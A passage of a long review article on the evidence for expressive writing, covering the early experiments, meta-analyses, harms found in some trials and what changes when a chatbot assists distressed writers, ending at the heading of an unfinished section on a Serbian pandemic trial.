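# When helping a distressed person write about their feelings helps and when it harms

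## What expressive writing is, and what a chatbot adds to it

Expressive writing is an exercise in which a person writes about their deepest thoughts and feelings on an upsetting experience, for a set time and over several sessions. Psychologists have tested it since the 1980s, nearly always with nobody answering the writer. People in distress now ask chatbots for help with similar writing, including diary entries, poems and letters. One person may want help with a letter to a former partner that they do not intend to send, while another may want help with a letter for their parents to find after the writer's death.

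The two letters can look alike, since each addresses someone who will not answer and may contain affection, apology and blame. People have ordinary reasons for writing to a former partner without sending the letter. Yin and Xiao (2026), in *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, interviewed 20 people who had written unsent messages, most often in a phone's notes app. Writing let them express feelings that seemed too risky to voice, and gave them time to pause and think about the relationship. The letter to the parents is a suicide note, and writing one can be a step towards an attempt. A helper who treats the two requests alike will either turn away someone who is coping or assist someone who is preparing to die, and the wording of the request may not show which it is.

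### The 1986 experiment and the standard protocol

In November 1983, two psychologists at Southern Methodist University had 46 students write for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings (Pennebaker and Beall, 1986, *Confronting a Traumatic Event*). They randomly assigned the students to four groups. Twelve students did control writing, which means they wrote about neutral topics (their living room, their shoes, a tree) for comparison. The rest wrote about their own upsetting experiences. Twelve of them described only their feelings, eleven only the facts, and eleven both.

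Each student wrote alone in a cubicle, then put the essay in a box, identified by a number instead of a name. The researchers chose writing over talking because they wanted to study disclosure without social feedback. The most common subjects were deaths, break-ups and family fights. One man wrote that he had considered suicide because he thought he had disappointed his parents, so suicidal thoughts appeared in this kind of writing from the start, though he was describing past ones.

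Writing about feelings made the students feel worse at first. On a scale that added up ratings of moods such as sadness, guilt and anxiety, the scores of students who wrote about both facts and feelings rose by an average of 3.8 points over a session, while the controls' scores fell by 1.0. The benefit showed up later, in the records of the university health centre. Students who had written about both facts and feelings averaged 0.54 visits for illness both before and after the experiment. The average rose from 0.33 to 1.33 for the controls, and from 0.33 to 1.58 for students who had written only about feelings.

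The "before" period covered about eleven weeks and the "after" period six months, so visits would ordinarily have risen, and the benefit was that they didn't. The group had eleven students, so an average of 0.54 visits means about six in all. The difference between the groups also fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = .055, when researchers normally require less than .05). Pennebaker and Beall called the results "promising rather than definitive". They also pointed out that some students had taken up writing on their own afterwards, which makes it harder to tell what effect the four evenings had.

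Hundreds of trials followed, and most used a similar format. In *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process*, Pennebaker (1997) describes participants writing for 15 to 30 minutes on three to five days, usually for three or four sessions. Researchers ask them to let go and explore their deepest emotions and thoughts, ignore spelling and grammar, and keep writing until the time is up. The researchers promise confidentiality and give no feedback.

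*Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005) turned the protocol into advice for clinicians. The patient should choose the topic, write in private for 20 minutes, and then have 10 minutes to regain composure. The clinician should not comment, and should read the text only if the patient wants it. Wilhelm, a psychiatrist, used the exercise with hospital patients who harmed themselves, but always alongside other treatment, with a follow-up appointment and a plan in case the patient became distressed. Wilhelm also made exceptions to the rule against commenting, giving some feedback later to patients who asked for it.

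### Three accounts of why it might help

Pennebaker first proposed that expressive writing works by releasing inhibition. On this account, holding back thoughts and feelings about a trauma takes bodily effort, which acts as a constant low-level stress, and putting the experience into words relieves it. People who conceal traumas do tend to have more health problems, but Pennebaker conceded in 1997 that there was still no good evidence that disclosure improves health by lowering inhibition. In one trial, people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already told others about as from writing about secret ones. In *Emotional Expression and Physical Health*, Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) had some participants write about imaginary traumas. These participants' physical health also improved, even though they had nothing to release.

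The exposure account comes from the treatment of post-traumatic stress, in which patients face a memory repeatedly until it becomes less distressing. Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018), in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*, distinguish two processes: habituation, in which the reaction to the memory weakens with repetition, and extinction, in which the person learns that confronting the memory brings no bad consequence. Sloan and Marx (2004), in *A Closer Examination of the Structured Written Disclosure Procedure*, tested the account in a randomised trial that tracked bodily reactions during the sessions. Baikie and Wilhelm consider the trial some support for it, at least for the emotional benefits. But the account doesn't easily explain why many participants benefit while changing topic from one session to the next, or why sessions help when they are typically far shorter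 than the 45 to 90 minutes that habituation is supposed to need.

The third account is that writing helps because people form a coherent story. Pennebaker's group wrote a program to count types of words in essays from six trials. Health improved most in people who used more causal words ("because", "reason") and insight words ("understand", "realize") as the days went by. Their essays began as disorganised descriptions and ended as stories. In a separate experiment, students who expressed a trauma through bodily movement alone said they felt better, but only those who moved and then wrote improved in physical health and grades. The word counts show a correlation, and people who are already recovering may write more coherently. Smyth, True and Souto (2001), in *Effects of writing about traumatic experiences*, therefore tested experimentally whether people must form a narrative to benefit,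 and Baikie and Wilhelm read the result as evidence that they do.

None of the three covers all the findings. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* (Valtonen, 2020) quotes the psychologist Laura King as saying that expressive writing has health benefits and that "no one really knows why". Later pooled analyses have cast doubt on those benefits, at least for depression.

### What changes when a model takes part

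A chatbot replies, suggests words, may write the text itself, and sets no time limit. The original protocol included none of this, so the trials offer only indirect evidence about its effects.

A chatbot adds a reply to expressive writing. In an experiment by Pennebaker, Hughes and O'Heeron (1987), in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, some people spoke about a trauma alone into a tape recorder and others to a silent "confessor" behind a curtain. The listener's mere presence inhibited their talking. But Pennebaker also reports that talking to a therapist had effects comparable to writing. He cites another study in which students wrote either on paper they would hand in or on a pad that erased the words, and their reactions did not differ. These findings suggest that the benefit does not depend on a reply, but they leave open whether a reply adds to it or spoils it. Some early evidence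 that it may help comes from a comparison described in PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, in which venting to a chatbot eased anger and frustration more than ordinary journaling did.

A chatbot can also respond when someone writes about wanting to die, which a notebook cannot do. In a later essay, *GPT as a friend* (2023), Pennebaker asked what should happen if users told such a system that they were suicidal, and argued that its builders must put safeguards in place.

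Suggested words raise a different problem, because they may steer what a person writes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who watched replays of themselves writing about social media with an assistant built to take one side. They had accepted suggestions that introduced new topics and framings, yet still felt in control. An opinion piece differs greatly from a diary entry, but a despairing writer who accepts a phrase about hopelessness could be steered in the same way. Questions also affect word choice. In *Actor's Note* (2026), actors who kept journals in a character's voice used more negative emotion words when an AI asked them questions. That increase isn't necessarily helpful, because in Pennebaker's word counts a moderate number of negative words went with better health and a very high number with worse health.

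When the model writes the text itself, what the writer loses depends on which explanation of the benefit is right. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, notes that co-writing can make expression easier while shifting effort and ownership away from the writer. If writing helps by releasing what a person has held back, someone who has told the chatbot what happened may already have most of the benefit. If it helps through exposure to the memory, a letter generated in seconds leaves little time for that. If it helps because the writer builds a story, a model that supplies a well-ordered one in the first session has taken over the part that helps. A goodbye letter raises the opposite concern, because the model's help makes it easier to prepare for death.

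In the 1983 experiment, the experimenter came back after 15 minutes. Baikie and Wilhelm advise a maximum of 20 so that the task does not seem overwhelming, although they let patients continue if they wish. A chatbot session lasts as long as the person keeps typing, unless the chatbot's maker has built in a limit. Long sessions carry a risk of rumination, which means going over distress and its causes repeatedly without reaching a resolution. In an experiment Valtonen describes, twenty students spent 15 minutes a day for three days thinking about their worst experience, and another twenty wrote about theirs for the same time. Four weeks later the writers reported higher life satisfaction and better mental health than the thinkers, who had also become less satisfied with life than an untreated group. Someone in a long chatbot conversation is writing, but can still go over the same distress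 repeatedly, as people can when they only think about it.

### Self-harm, preparation and rehearsal

Self-harm is deliberately injuring oneself or risking injury, with or without intent to die. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2011), in *Self-directed Violence Surveillance*, calls this "self-directed violence" and classifies it by whether there is evidence of suicidal intent. Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. A preparatory act is a step towards a suicide attempt, taken before there is any potential for harm. It must go beyond a thought or spoken statement, and the CDC gives writing a suicide note as an example.

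The Columbia scale, an interview that clinicians and researchers use to rate suicide risk, puts preparation in the same place. Columbia University's *Scoring and Data Analysis Guide for Clinical Trials* lists ten categories, from a wish to be dead up to suicide. Preparatory acts are sixth, just after ideation with a specific plan and intent and just before an attempt that the person breaks off. Chat somewhat blurs the boundary between ideation and preparation. Typing "I want to die" expresses a thought, but asking for a finished letter to leave behind is preparation if the person means to use it.

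The distinction matters because many people think about suicide and never act. In *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, O'Connor and Kirtley (2018) attribute suicidal ideation to feelings of defeat and entrapment, and the move from ideation to behaviour to a separate group of factors. Rehearsal of self-harm, which means imagining, describing or preparing a future act in a way that may make it more likely, would affect that move. Holmes, Crane and colleagues (2007), in *Imagery about suicide in depression*, took this concern from everyday psychology, where people who imagine revising for an exam become more likely to do it. But *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* notes that imagery deters some people from attempting suicide, so a vivid description of the act does not prove that someone is rehearsing it.

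Therapeutic writing assistance is help, from a person or a model, with writing meant to help the writer understand or bear their feelings better. Because it is defined by its purpose and rehearsal is defined by its likely effect, one text can fit both definitions. For example, a person who writes about a planned death to feel calmer may succeed and also come closer to acting on the plan.

### How to read the trials

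Researchers report the results of writing trials as an effect size, written d or g. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people who did expressive writing end up 2 points better on average than the controls, d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer is then better off than about 58% of the controls. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

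A moderator is a trait of the person or the task that changes the size or direction of an effect. Reinhold and colleagues pooled 39 trials and found larger effects on depressive symptoms when people wrote in more sessions and on a more specific topic, so the number of sessions and the specificity of the topic are both moderators. Overall, they found no reliable long-term difference between the groups, which is called a null result. A null result doesn't prove that writing does nothing, since a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

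A trial has an adverse result when the people who did the writing fared worse than the comparison group, as Baikie and Wilhelm report for one trial with adult survivors of childhood abuse. A drop in mood right after a session is not an adverse result by itself, because it also occurs in trials where the writers later do better. Writing can also harm some participants without producing an adverse result. If it helps half of them and hurts the other half by the same amount, the trial will show no average effect.

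## How much writing about feelings helps on average

On average, expressive writing helps people a little or not at all, and the estimates have shrunk as researchers have run more trials. These estimates come from meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many trials and give larger trials more weight. The average effect was nearly half a standard deviation in 1998, but by 2018 the average effect on depression was close to zero. Writing has helped more as a treatment for post-traumatic stress, especially when a therapist is involved.

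### The estimates from 1998 to 2023

The high early figure, d = 0.47, comes from *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998), which pooled 13 randomised experiments with 806 physically and psychologically healthy people. It is the average difference by which writers were better off than controls at least a month after the writing. One experiment with 40 people had an effect of 2.06, and without it the average fell to 0.41.

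Smyth's average mixes very different outcomes. Psychological well-being (0.66) and bodily measures such as immune function (0.68) improved most. The effect was smaller for reported health (0.42), which included visits to a health centre, and for things like grades and finding a new job (0.33). Habits such as drinking and exercise hardly changed (0.03). Pennebaker had co-written eight of the 13 studies, but the other five had slightly larger effects, so his involvement doesn't explain the result. The well-being figure is harder to trust because it averaged 1.04 in unpublished studies and 0.25 in published ones, the reverse of what reviewers usually find.

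Frisina, Borod and Lepore (2004) pooled nine studies of patients with physical or psychiatric conditions. According to Reinhold and colleagues, the patients' physical health improved slightly (d = 0.21), but their psychological health did not reliably improve.

A review published a year later found less evidence of benefit. In *Does emotional disclosure have any effects?*, Meads and Nouwen (2005) examined 61 trials of healthy and ill people and found no clear improvement in objectively measured physical health or in most other outcomes. They concluded that the favourable opinion of the exercise needed reassessing. Mogk and colleagues (2006) used different rules for choosing trials and reached much the same conclusion.

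The largest analysis, *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006), appeared that same year and combined 146 randomised studies, many of them dissertations. The average correlation between doing the writing and faring better was r = .075, equivalent to a d of about 0.15. By convention that is less than a small effect, though the sample was large enough for it to be statistically significant. The effect on depression was about the same size (r = .073).

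Reinhold and colleagues then tried to reproduce the depression result in physically healthy adults not selected for trauma. Their 39 trials included 4,009 people. Right after the last session, the writers' depression scores had improved by 0.09 more than the controls'. The difference was 0.03 at both the first follow-up, about six months later on average, and the second, after about 16 months. Neither later figure differs reliably from zero. One trial had reported a very large benefit of 2.1. Without that trial, the six-month average was 0.01 in the controls' favour, and the largest benefit within the margin of error was 0.03.

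Guo (2023) analyzed trials with a follow-up and found a small improvement that emerged only after a delay. The analysis covered 31 trials with 4,012 people who were healthy or had symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, according to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*. Reinhold's group, by contrast, found a tiny effect immediately and none later. The results may differ because Guo counted anxiety and stress as well as depression. Another 2023 analysis covered 11 trials in Asian populations, many of them with Chinese or Chinese American women treated for breast cancer. Its results for quality of life and related outcomes were null, with a difference between writers and controls of g = 0.05 at the first follow-up and 0.04 at the second.

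### What 0.47 and 0.15 mean for one person

The effect size can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person who wrote about their feelings is better off than a randomly chosen person from the control group. That chance is 50% if writing has no effect and higher if it helps.

The calculation assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The difference between two randomly chosen people's scores varies √2 (about 1.41) times as much as a single person's score. The calculation therefore divides d by 1.41 and finds the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the result.

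- For Frattaroli's d of 0.15, the division gives 0.106, and about 54% of the curve lies below that point.
- For Smyth's d of 0.47, it gives 0.332, and the share is about 63%.

With an effect size of 0.15, the writer does better than the control in 54 of 100 such pairs. With the effect size of 0.03 that Reinhold and colleagues found after six months, the writer does better in 51.

Smyth illustrated his result with an illness rate that falls from 61% to 38%. Those rates come from a conventional way of displaying a correlation (here .23) as a gap of 23 percentage points centred on 50%, not from observed cases of illness. They describe the same effect as the 63% figure but make it look larger.

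Frattaroli argued that an average effect of 0.15 is worth having because writing is free, non-invasive and can be done alone. Reinhold and colleagues were much harsher about depression, concluding that three 20-minute sessions of free writing can't count as a treatment for it. They suggested that researchers could use expressive writing as the inactive comparison when testing real treatments. Frattaroli's argument is a good one if writing harms nobody, but it is hard to tell from the averages whether it does.

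### Why the analyses disagree

The results differ partly because the analyses covered different people and outcomes. Smyth studied healthy people, mostly students, and averaged outcomes as varied as antibodies and exam grades. Frisina's group studied patients. Reinhold's group looked only at depression scores and excluded people selected for physical illness or trauma, two groups that may gain more. The depression analyses are the most relevant to whether writing relieves low mood.

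Frattaroli also used a different statistical model. Smyth and Frisina's group had used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every trial measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. That assumption is hard to believe for Smyth's 13 results, which varied more than chance would produce. Frattaroli's random-effects model allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. This allows conclusions about trials outside the sample, and normally gives a wider margin of error.

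Weak trials may also have inflated the early figures. Meads and Nouwen scored the 61 trials they reviewed on the Jadad scale, which awards up to five points for how well a report describes randomisation, blinding and dropouts, and the median score was zero. They also noticed that researchers had measured more outcomes than they reported, so they could have left out disappointing results. But Reinhold and colleagues found no link between a trial's risk of bias and the size of its effect, so weak methods are a plausible but unproven explanation.

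Several of the null results don't rule out a small benefit, so some of the conflict is only apparent. *Does therapeutic writing help people with long-term conditions?* (Nyssen, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found no reliable short-term effect on depression among 1,563 people, with an average benefit of 0.06. But the plausible range ran from a benefit of 0.29 to a harm of 0.17, which includes Frattaroli's 0.15. The six-month depression figure with the extreme trial removed is the hardest to reconcile with Frattaroli's result, because its range is so narrow.

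### Post-traumatic stress

Plain expressive writing works less well for post-traumatic stress than writing with a therapist's help, but both have better results for this condition than for other problems. Van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis (2013), in *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress*, pooled studies with 633 participants. In five comparisons with a waiting list, writing therapy substantially reduced trauma symptoms and depression in the short term. Reinhold and colleagues give the overall effect as g = 0.81. Writing therapy also did as well as trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, an established talking treatment, though only two comparisons support that. Trained therapists delivered the writing therapy in all of these studies, so it differs from studies in which students write alone. It is closer to written exposure therapy, a short treatment in which a therapist guides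 repeated written accounts of the trauma.

Gerger, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments compared with psychotherapy*, separated the two kinds of writing. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that researchers have seldom tested head to head. If some trials set plain writing against a waiting list, and others set psychotherapy against a waiting list, the two sets together give an estimate of plain writing against psychotherapy. Their network had 44 randomised trials and 7,724 participants. At the longest follow-up, the advantages over a waiting list were:

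- 0.78 for psychotherapy (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.10);
- 0.81 for enhanced writing, which adds therapist contact or individual assignments (0.61 to 1.02);
- 0.43 for plain expressive writing (0.21 to 0.65).

GoodTherapy, a directory of therapists, cites these figures as proof that expressive writing can be nearly as effective as psychotherapy. That is a fair reading for enhanced writing. The estimated effect of plain writing is little more than half that of psychotherapy, although the two intervals overlap.

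Even the 0.43 probably overstates the effect of writing about the trauma. Neutral writing, about nothing upsetting, also beat the waiting list. It gave people a routine, some attention from researchers and a reason to expect improvement, which people on the waiting list lacked. These must also account for part of plain writing's advantage. Gerger and colleagues say that problems in the trials prevent definite conclusions about how the treatments compare. They ask for larger trials that include all four, run by researchers with balanced preferences among them.

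### Cancer and other long-term illness

Nyssen and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of people with long-term conditions for Britain's National Health Service. In 59 of them, people did expressive writing without a facilitator. The reviewers found little or no evidence of benefit in HIV, breast cancer, asthma, psoriasis, chronic pain or the five studies of mental health conditions. The clearest exception was inflammatory joint disease, where four trials with 191 patients showed a short-term reduction in severity of 0.61. Across all the conditions, writing had no reliable effect on anxiety, or on depression in the short or long term. It seemed to reduce the use of medication but made no difference to visits to health centres, the outcome that had first drawn attention to expressive writing in the 1980s.

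*Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* independently supports the breast cancer result. It pooled 11 trials and found no reliable effect on negative mood in the first three months or on psychological health after that. In one trial, however, patients who were asked to find benefits in the experience reported less negative mood than controls.

Timing may matter in serious illness. In an earlier trial, long-term survivors of a stem cell transplant felt less distress after expressive writing combined with writing to support other patients. *Effects of expressive helping writing during stem cell transplant*, by Rini, Luta and colleagues, tested the same exercise with 366 patients around the time of the transplant, when symptoms are worst. The exercise had no effect on symptoms, distress or quality of life, and the researchers found no subgroup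 that benefited. They now recommend waiting until at least nine months after the transplant. That advice concerns blood cancer, but timing may also matter for anyone who starts writing in the middle of a crisis, as people who turn to a chatbot at night may well do.

### Adolescents and health workers

The average effect for young people is similar to the one Frattaroli found for people in general. Across 21 studies of 10- to 18-year-olds, the pooled effect was g = 0.127, with small improvements in emotional distress, problem behaviour, social adjustment and school participation. The reviewers found few reliable moderators, so these studies don't show which adolescents gain most.

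In *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues (2026) found seven studies that were too different from one another to pool, so there is no average effect for health workers. They report that improvements were most consistent for stress, depression and trauma symptoms, and that results for burnout were mixed. They also call the studies' quality generally good, which seems generous because only one of the seven was a randomised trial.

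Dropout makes the results of the two American studies hard to interpret. In one, 58 staff from a neurosurgical intensive care unit began an online programme of five weekly sessions. The 31 who finished saw their stress scores fall from about 51 to 32. In the other, 1,103 nurses enrolled, 430 completed at least one session and 154 completed all five, with no reliable change in stress. People who find writing useless or upsetting have good reason to stop, so an improvement among those who continue may partly reflect who stayed.

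### Writing about good things instead

Expressive writing can make people feel worse at first, and one possible remedy is to have them write about something pleasant instead. Researchers have asked people to describe a happy experience, write a letter of gratitude, or imagine a future in which everything has gone as well as possible (the "best possible self" exercise). Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 such studies in *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*. They note that researchers have warned against people doing traditional expressive writing alone at home, and they see positive writing as a safer form of self-help.

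Happiness, optimism and similar feelings improved most consistently, mainly with the best possible self and gratitude exercises. Anxiety, stress and physical health improved less consistently. This limits how much the exercises offer a distressed person, since they can make someone somewhat happier without relieving the distress. Hoult and colleagues also excluded anyone who had been diagnosed with a psychological or medical condition or was being treated for one.

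The reviewers rated 32 of the 51 studies poor, 19 fair and none good. The most common serious fault, in 24 studies, was analysing only the people who finished. The review also counts results study by study instead of pooling them, which can mislead. For example, it lists suicidal ideation among the outcomes that improved. In the trial behind that entry, suicidal ideation fell over time among students who wrote about positive experiences, but their results did not reliably differ from those of students who wrote about managing their time.

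### Sessions, topics and therapists

Reviewers have looked for factors that increase the average effect, but they contradict one another on several. The table gives Frattaroli's findings as Reinhold and colleagues report them.

| Feature of the writing | Smyth | Frattaroli | Reinhold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sessions | No link | Larger effects | Larger effects |
| Longer sessions | No link | Larger effects | No link |
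| Sessions spread over more days | Larger effects | No link | No link |
| A specific topic | Not tested | No link | Larger effects |

Frattaroli also found larger effects when the instructions told people more precisely what to write. Smyth found larger effects in studies with more men, but Reinhold found larger effects in studies with more women.

Any gains from more sessions or a specific topic are modest. In the depression analysis, each additional session was associated with an effect size 0.03 larger, and a specific topic, such as a recent divorce, with one about 0.1 larger. Going from three sessions to six would add 0.09, which still leaves the total well below 0.2. Reinhold and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The finding about sessions would not have been significant at the .05 level on the more usual two-tailed test. Trials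 also differ in many ways at once, so something else about the longer programmes could explain their results.

In this analysis, the effect of writing did not depend on how depressed participants were at the start or on whether they had a clinical diagnosis. So the disappointing average isn't simply due to testing people who had no depression to relieve. About four in ten of the writing groups with a known starting score had an average above the cut-off for mild depression. But only 6% of participants were patients with major depression, so the analysis provides little evidence about severe cases.

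Therapist support looks like the factor most likely to change how much writing helps. It could explain why writing therapy for trauma has an effect size of 0.81 and plain writing for depression has almost no effect. But the two sets of trials also differ in their patients, their instructions and often their control groups, any of which may contribute to the gap. Nyssen and colleagues found only five studies of facilitated writing. The results were encouraging, but the studies differed widely and their risk of bias was high or unclear. A chatbot can give individual assignments and reply to what a person writes, as a therapist in enhanced writing does. But the therapists in these trials were trained, and a chatbot's replies may not have the same effect.

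### Harm that an average can hide

Reviewers have seldom looked for harm. Smyth came closest. He asked whether writing was beneficial, useless or harmful, and pooled the distress people reported immediately afterwards. Distress increased by d = 0.84, a larger effect than the later benefit of d = 0.47. Studies in which people became more upset did not find larger benefits later, so distress after a session is not evidence that the writing is helping.

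Later reviewers mostly recorded averages. Reinhold and colleagues analysed mean changes in depression and did not count the people who got worse. Hoult and colleagues' list of the data they took from each study includes whether people typed or wrote by hand, but not adverse events, and Guasconi and colleagues don't list adverse events either. The contents pages of Nyssen's assessment have headings for depression, anxiety and costs, but none for harms. Gerger and colleagues did compare how acceptable the treatments were, which in this kind of analysis usually means how many people dropped out. Dropout is a poor measure of harm, since a person can leave because they feel better, or stay and get worse.

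The average effect can be positive even if writing seriously harms a minority. If nine in ten writers gained 0.25 standard deviations and the tenth lost 0.75, the average gain would be (0.9 × 0.25) − (0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15, the same as Frattaroli's figure.

In principle the harm would make the writers' scores more spread out than the controls', because people who react in opposite directions end up further apart. But if the reactions are unrelated to how people were doing at the start, the spread in this example would be only about 4% wider. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 4,000 people in each group, and Reinhold's 39 trials had about 4,000 altogether.

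Apart from the one extreme result, the trials in the depression analysis agreed closely with one another. This doesn't rule out the possibility that writing helped some people and hurt others, because the trials would agree just as closely if each included the same mixture of the two. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that some participants may benefit while many others do not.

Hoult and colleagues describe two trials of positive writing in which this may have happened. Neither found an average effect on depression. In one trial, of people caring for a relative or friend, depression fell among those who were good at identifying their feelings. In the other, of adults prone to negative moods, it fell more than in the control group among those who were very inhibited around other people. Researchers who check enough traits will find some patterns by chance, so both results need to be replicated.

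Some of these trials included suicidal people from early on. Smyth notes that in one of the 13 studies he pooled, which had 130 participants, 11% of the students wrote about thoughts of suicide. Their outcomes were averaged with everyone else's, so the pooled figure cannot show whether the writing helped them.

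## Trials in which expressive writing made people worse

People often feel worse straight after expressive writing, but this usually passes. In a few trials, however, the writers fared worse than the comparison group in ways that this temporary effect may not explain. In the most worrying case, recently separated adults who were still searching for meaning in the break-up were more distressed months later if they had written about their feelings than if they had written about their daily routine.

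Researchers have proposed that writing does harm when the upsetting event is still going on or when the writer is already ruminating about it. The evidence so far is mixed, but the question matters because many people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter or a diary entry probably fit one of those descriptions.

### The dip after a session

The dip in mood after writing can be large. In *Expressive writing intervention and self-reported physical health outcomes*, a nationwide trial with Danish breast cancer patients, the writers' mood straight after the sessions was 0.84 to 1.04 standard deviations worse than the controls'. At three and nine months, the groups did not differ reliably in physical symptoms or in how often they visited or phoned their family doctor. Those outcomes concern bodily health, so they can't rule out lasting distress, but they give no sign that the bad moods did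 lasting damage.

How bad writers seem to feel also depends on what they are asked. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* asked people about the event they had just described and about another difficult event they had not written about. They felt stronger, less upset and less avoidant about the event they had described. A person can therefore be in a worse mood overall yet feel better about the event that caused it. In *Feasibility and acceptability of expressive writing with postpartum women*, new mothers rated expressive writing both more positively and more negatively than other mothers rated control writing. Among those who added comments, fewer described a negative experience than a positive or a mixed one.

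To find lasting harm, researchers have to check on the writers again after their moods have had time to settle. They also have to compare the writers with similar people who did something else, because distressed people get better or worse for many reasons besides writing.

### Writing after a marital separation

David Sbarra, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, was looking for ways to help people recover from the end of a marriage. In *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation* (2013), he and his colleagues randomly assigned 90 adults, 32 of them men, to one of three kinds of writing. Participants had separated about three months earlier on average, and wrote for 20 minutes a day on three consecutive days.

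One group did traditional expressive writing about the relationship and its end. Another wrote about the same feelings as a story, with a beginning, a middle and an imagined end in the future. The controls recorded ordinary activities, such as what they had eaten for breakfast, and left out emotions and opinions.

The researchers expected both expressive groups to do better than the controls, and the storytellers to do best. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, they also expected the largest gains among people who brooded or were searching for meaning. Instead, at follow-ups lasting up to nine months, people who were searching for meaning had reliably worse emotional outcomes after either kind of expressive writing than after control writing. In the control group, people searching for meaning were the least disturbed by the separation.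 Blue (2012) reports in *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* that people who were not brooding did about equally well whatever they wrote.

The result is hard to interpret because every group in the trial did some writing. Searchers who did expressive writing could have ended up worse off than searchers who did control writing because expressive writing harmed them, or because it had no effect and control writing helped. The second explanation is a real possibility, since searchers in the control group did well. Sbarra suggested that writing about mundane tasks helps people stop brooding and get back to organising their lives, but said further research would have to show whether it is better than keeping no journal.

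The trial was also small. If the three groups were equal, each had 30 people, and the finding depends only on those who were searching for meaning. The researchers had chosen in advance to look at brooding and the search for meaning, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found by searching the data afterwards. But the result contradicted their prediction and came from a small subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

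### "Searching for meaning" and rumination

The paper's abstract describes the people who did badly as "judged to be actively engaged in a search for meaning", while the university's press release calls them "high ruminators". These are different, and the researchers assessed them separately. The Association for Psychological Science describes brooding as a fairly stable tendency to become preoccupied with questions such as "why me?". A search for meaning also involves a lot of rumination, but it aims at a new understanding of what happened and may include rethinking basic goals and beliefs.

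A reader's comment under the Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some* appears to quote the researchers' reasoning. They regarded the search for meaning as more of a temporary state than rumination is, and wanted to know whether it mattered after accounting for how much people said they ruminated. The word "judged" in the comment suggests that raters scored the search for meaning, whereas people reported their own rumination on a questionnaire.

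According to the association's account, expressive writing went badly for both kinds of people. Sbarra also grouped them together when explaining the result, referring to people who search for meaning or go over the experience again and again. The safest conclusion seems to be that the harm, if it was harm, fell on people who were still preoccupied with the separation.

People who are searching for meaning have usually not found it yet. In *Coping with Stressful Events*, people who were more engaged in making meaning told less coherent stories about bad events. They also used more "cognitive" words, which were associated with better health in Pennebaker's word counts, but using these words was unrelated to whether people had found a meaning. One explanation for the separation trial's result is that a long, fruitless search makes people feel worse, and that writing about an unanswered question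 three times adds to their sense of futility.

### Whether forming a story protects people

In *Tell me a story*, the same team (Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues, 2017) used data from the trial to test whether people recover by turning a separation into a story. They analysed 109 people. The original paper counted the 90 who completed their assigned writing task, so the extra 19 may be people who did not finish.

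The reanalysis concerned "psychological overinvolvement", or being so immersed in a painful experience that one can't get any distance from it. The researchers measured this by combining a rumination questionnaire, the words people used when talking about the separation, and ratings by independent coders. People who were less overinvolved said they had a more coherent story of the separation, whichever kind of writing they had done. Those with a more coherent story were less depressed and less distressed about the divorce seven and a half months later. The link from overinvolvement, through coherence, to these later outcomes differed in strength between the writing groups.

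This fits the theory that writing helps by producing a coherent story, but like Pennebaker's word counts, it is only a correlation. In the randomised comparison, the instruction to write a story did not protect people who were searching for meaning. A chatbot that prompts a user to turn a break-up into a story would be giving much the same instruction.

Another reanalysis, by Bourassa, Allen and colleagues (2017) in *Impact of Narrative Expressive Writing on Heart Rate, Heart Rate Variability*, looked at the same people's heart activity instead of their moods and found a benefit. About eight months after the writing, the storytellers had lower heart rates than both other groups and more variation in the time between heartbeats, which is generally a sign of good health. The difference held at rest, during a stressful maths task and when the experimenters reminded people of the divorce. It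 did not depend on how much people ruminated, according to Blue (2017) in *Narrative Journaling May Help Heart's Health Post-Divorce*.

Bourassa's explanation is that mood and physiology don't always change together. One of the two findings could also be a fluke, because the sample was small and the researchers measured many things.

People who ruminate more tend to be more distressed later, even when nobody assigns them a writing exercise. Bourassa, Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Overinvolvement, Emotional Distress, and Daily Affect Following Marital Dissolution*, followed a new sample of 138 recently separated adults for five months. Those who were more overinvolved at the start were more distressed at the end, although overinvolvement did not predict whether their distress rose or fell in between. Most of the link came from the rumination questionnaire, while the word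 counts and coders' ratings added little, which suggests that rumination is hard to recognise from a person's words alone.

### The Serbian pandemic trial

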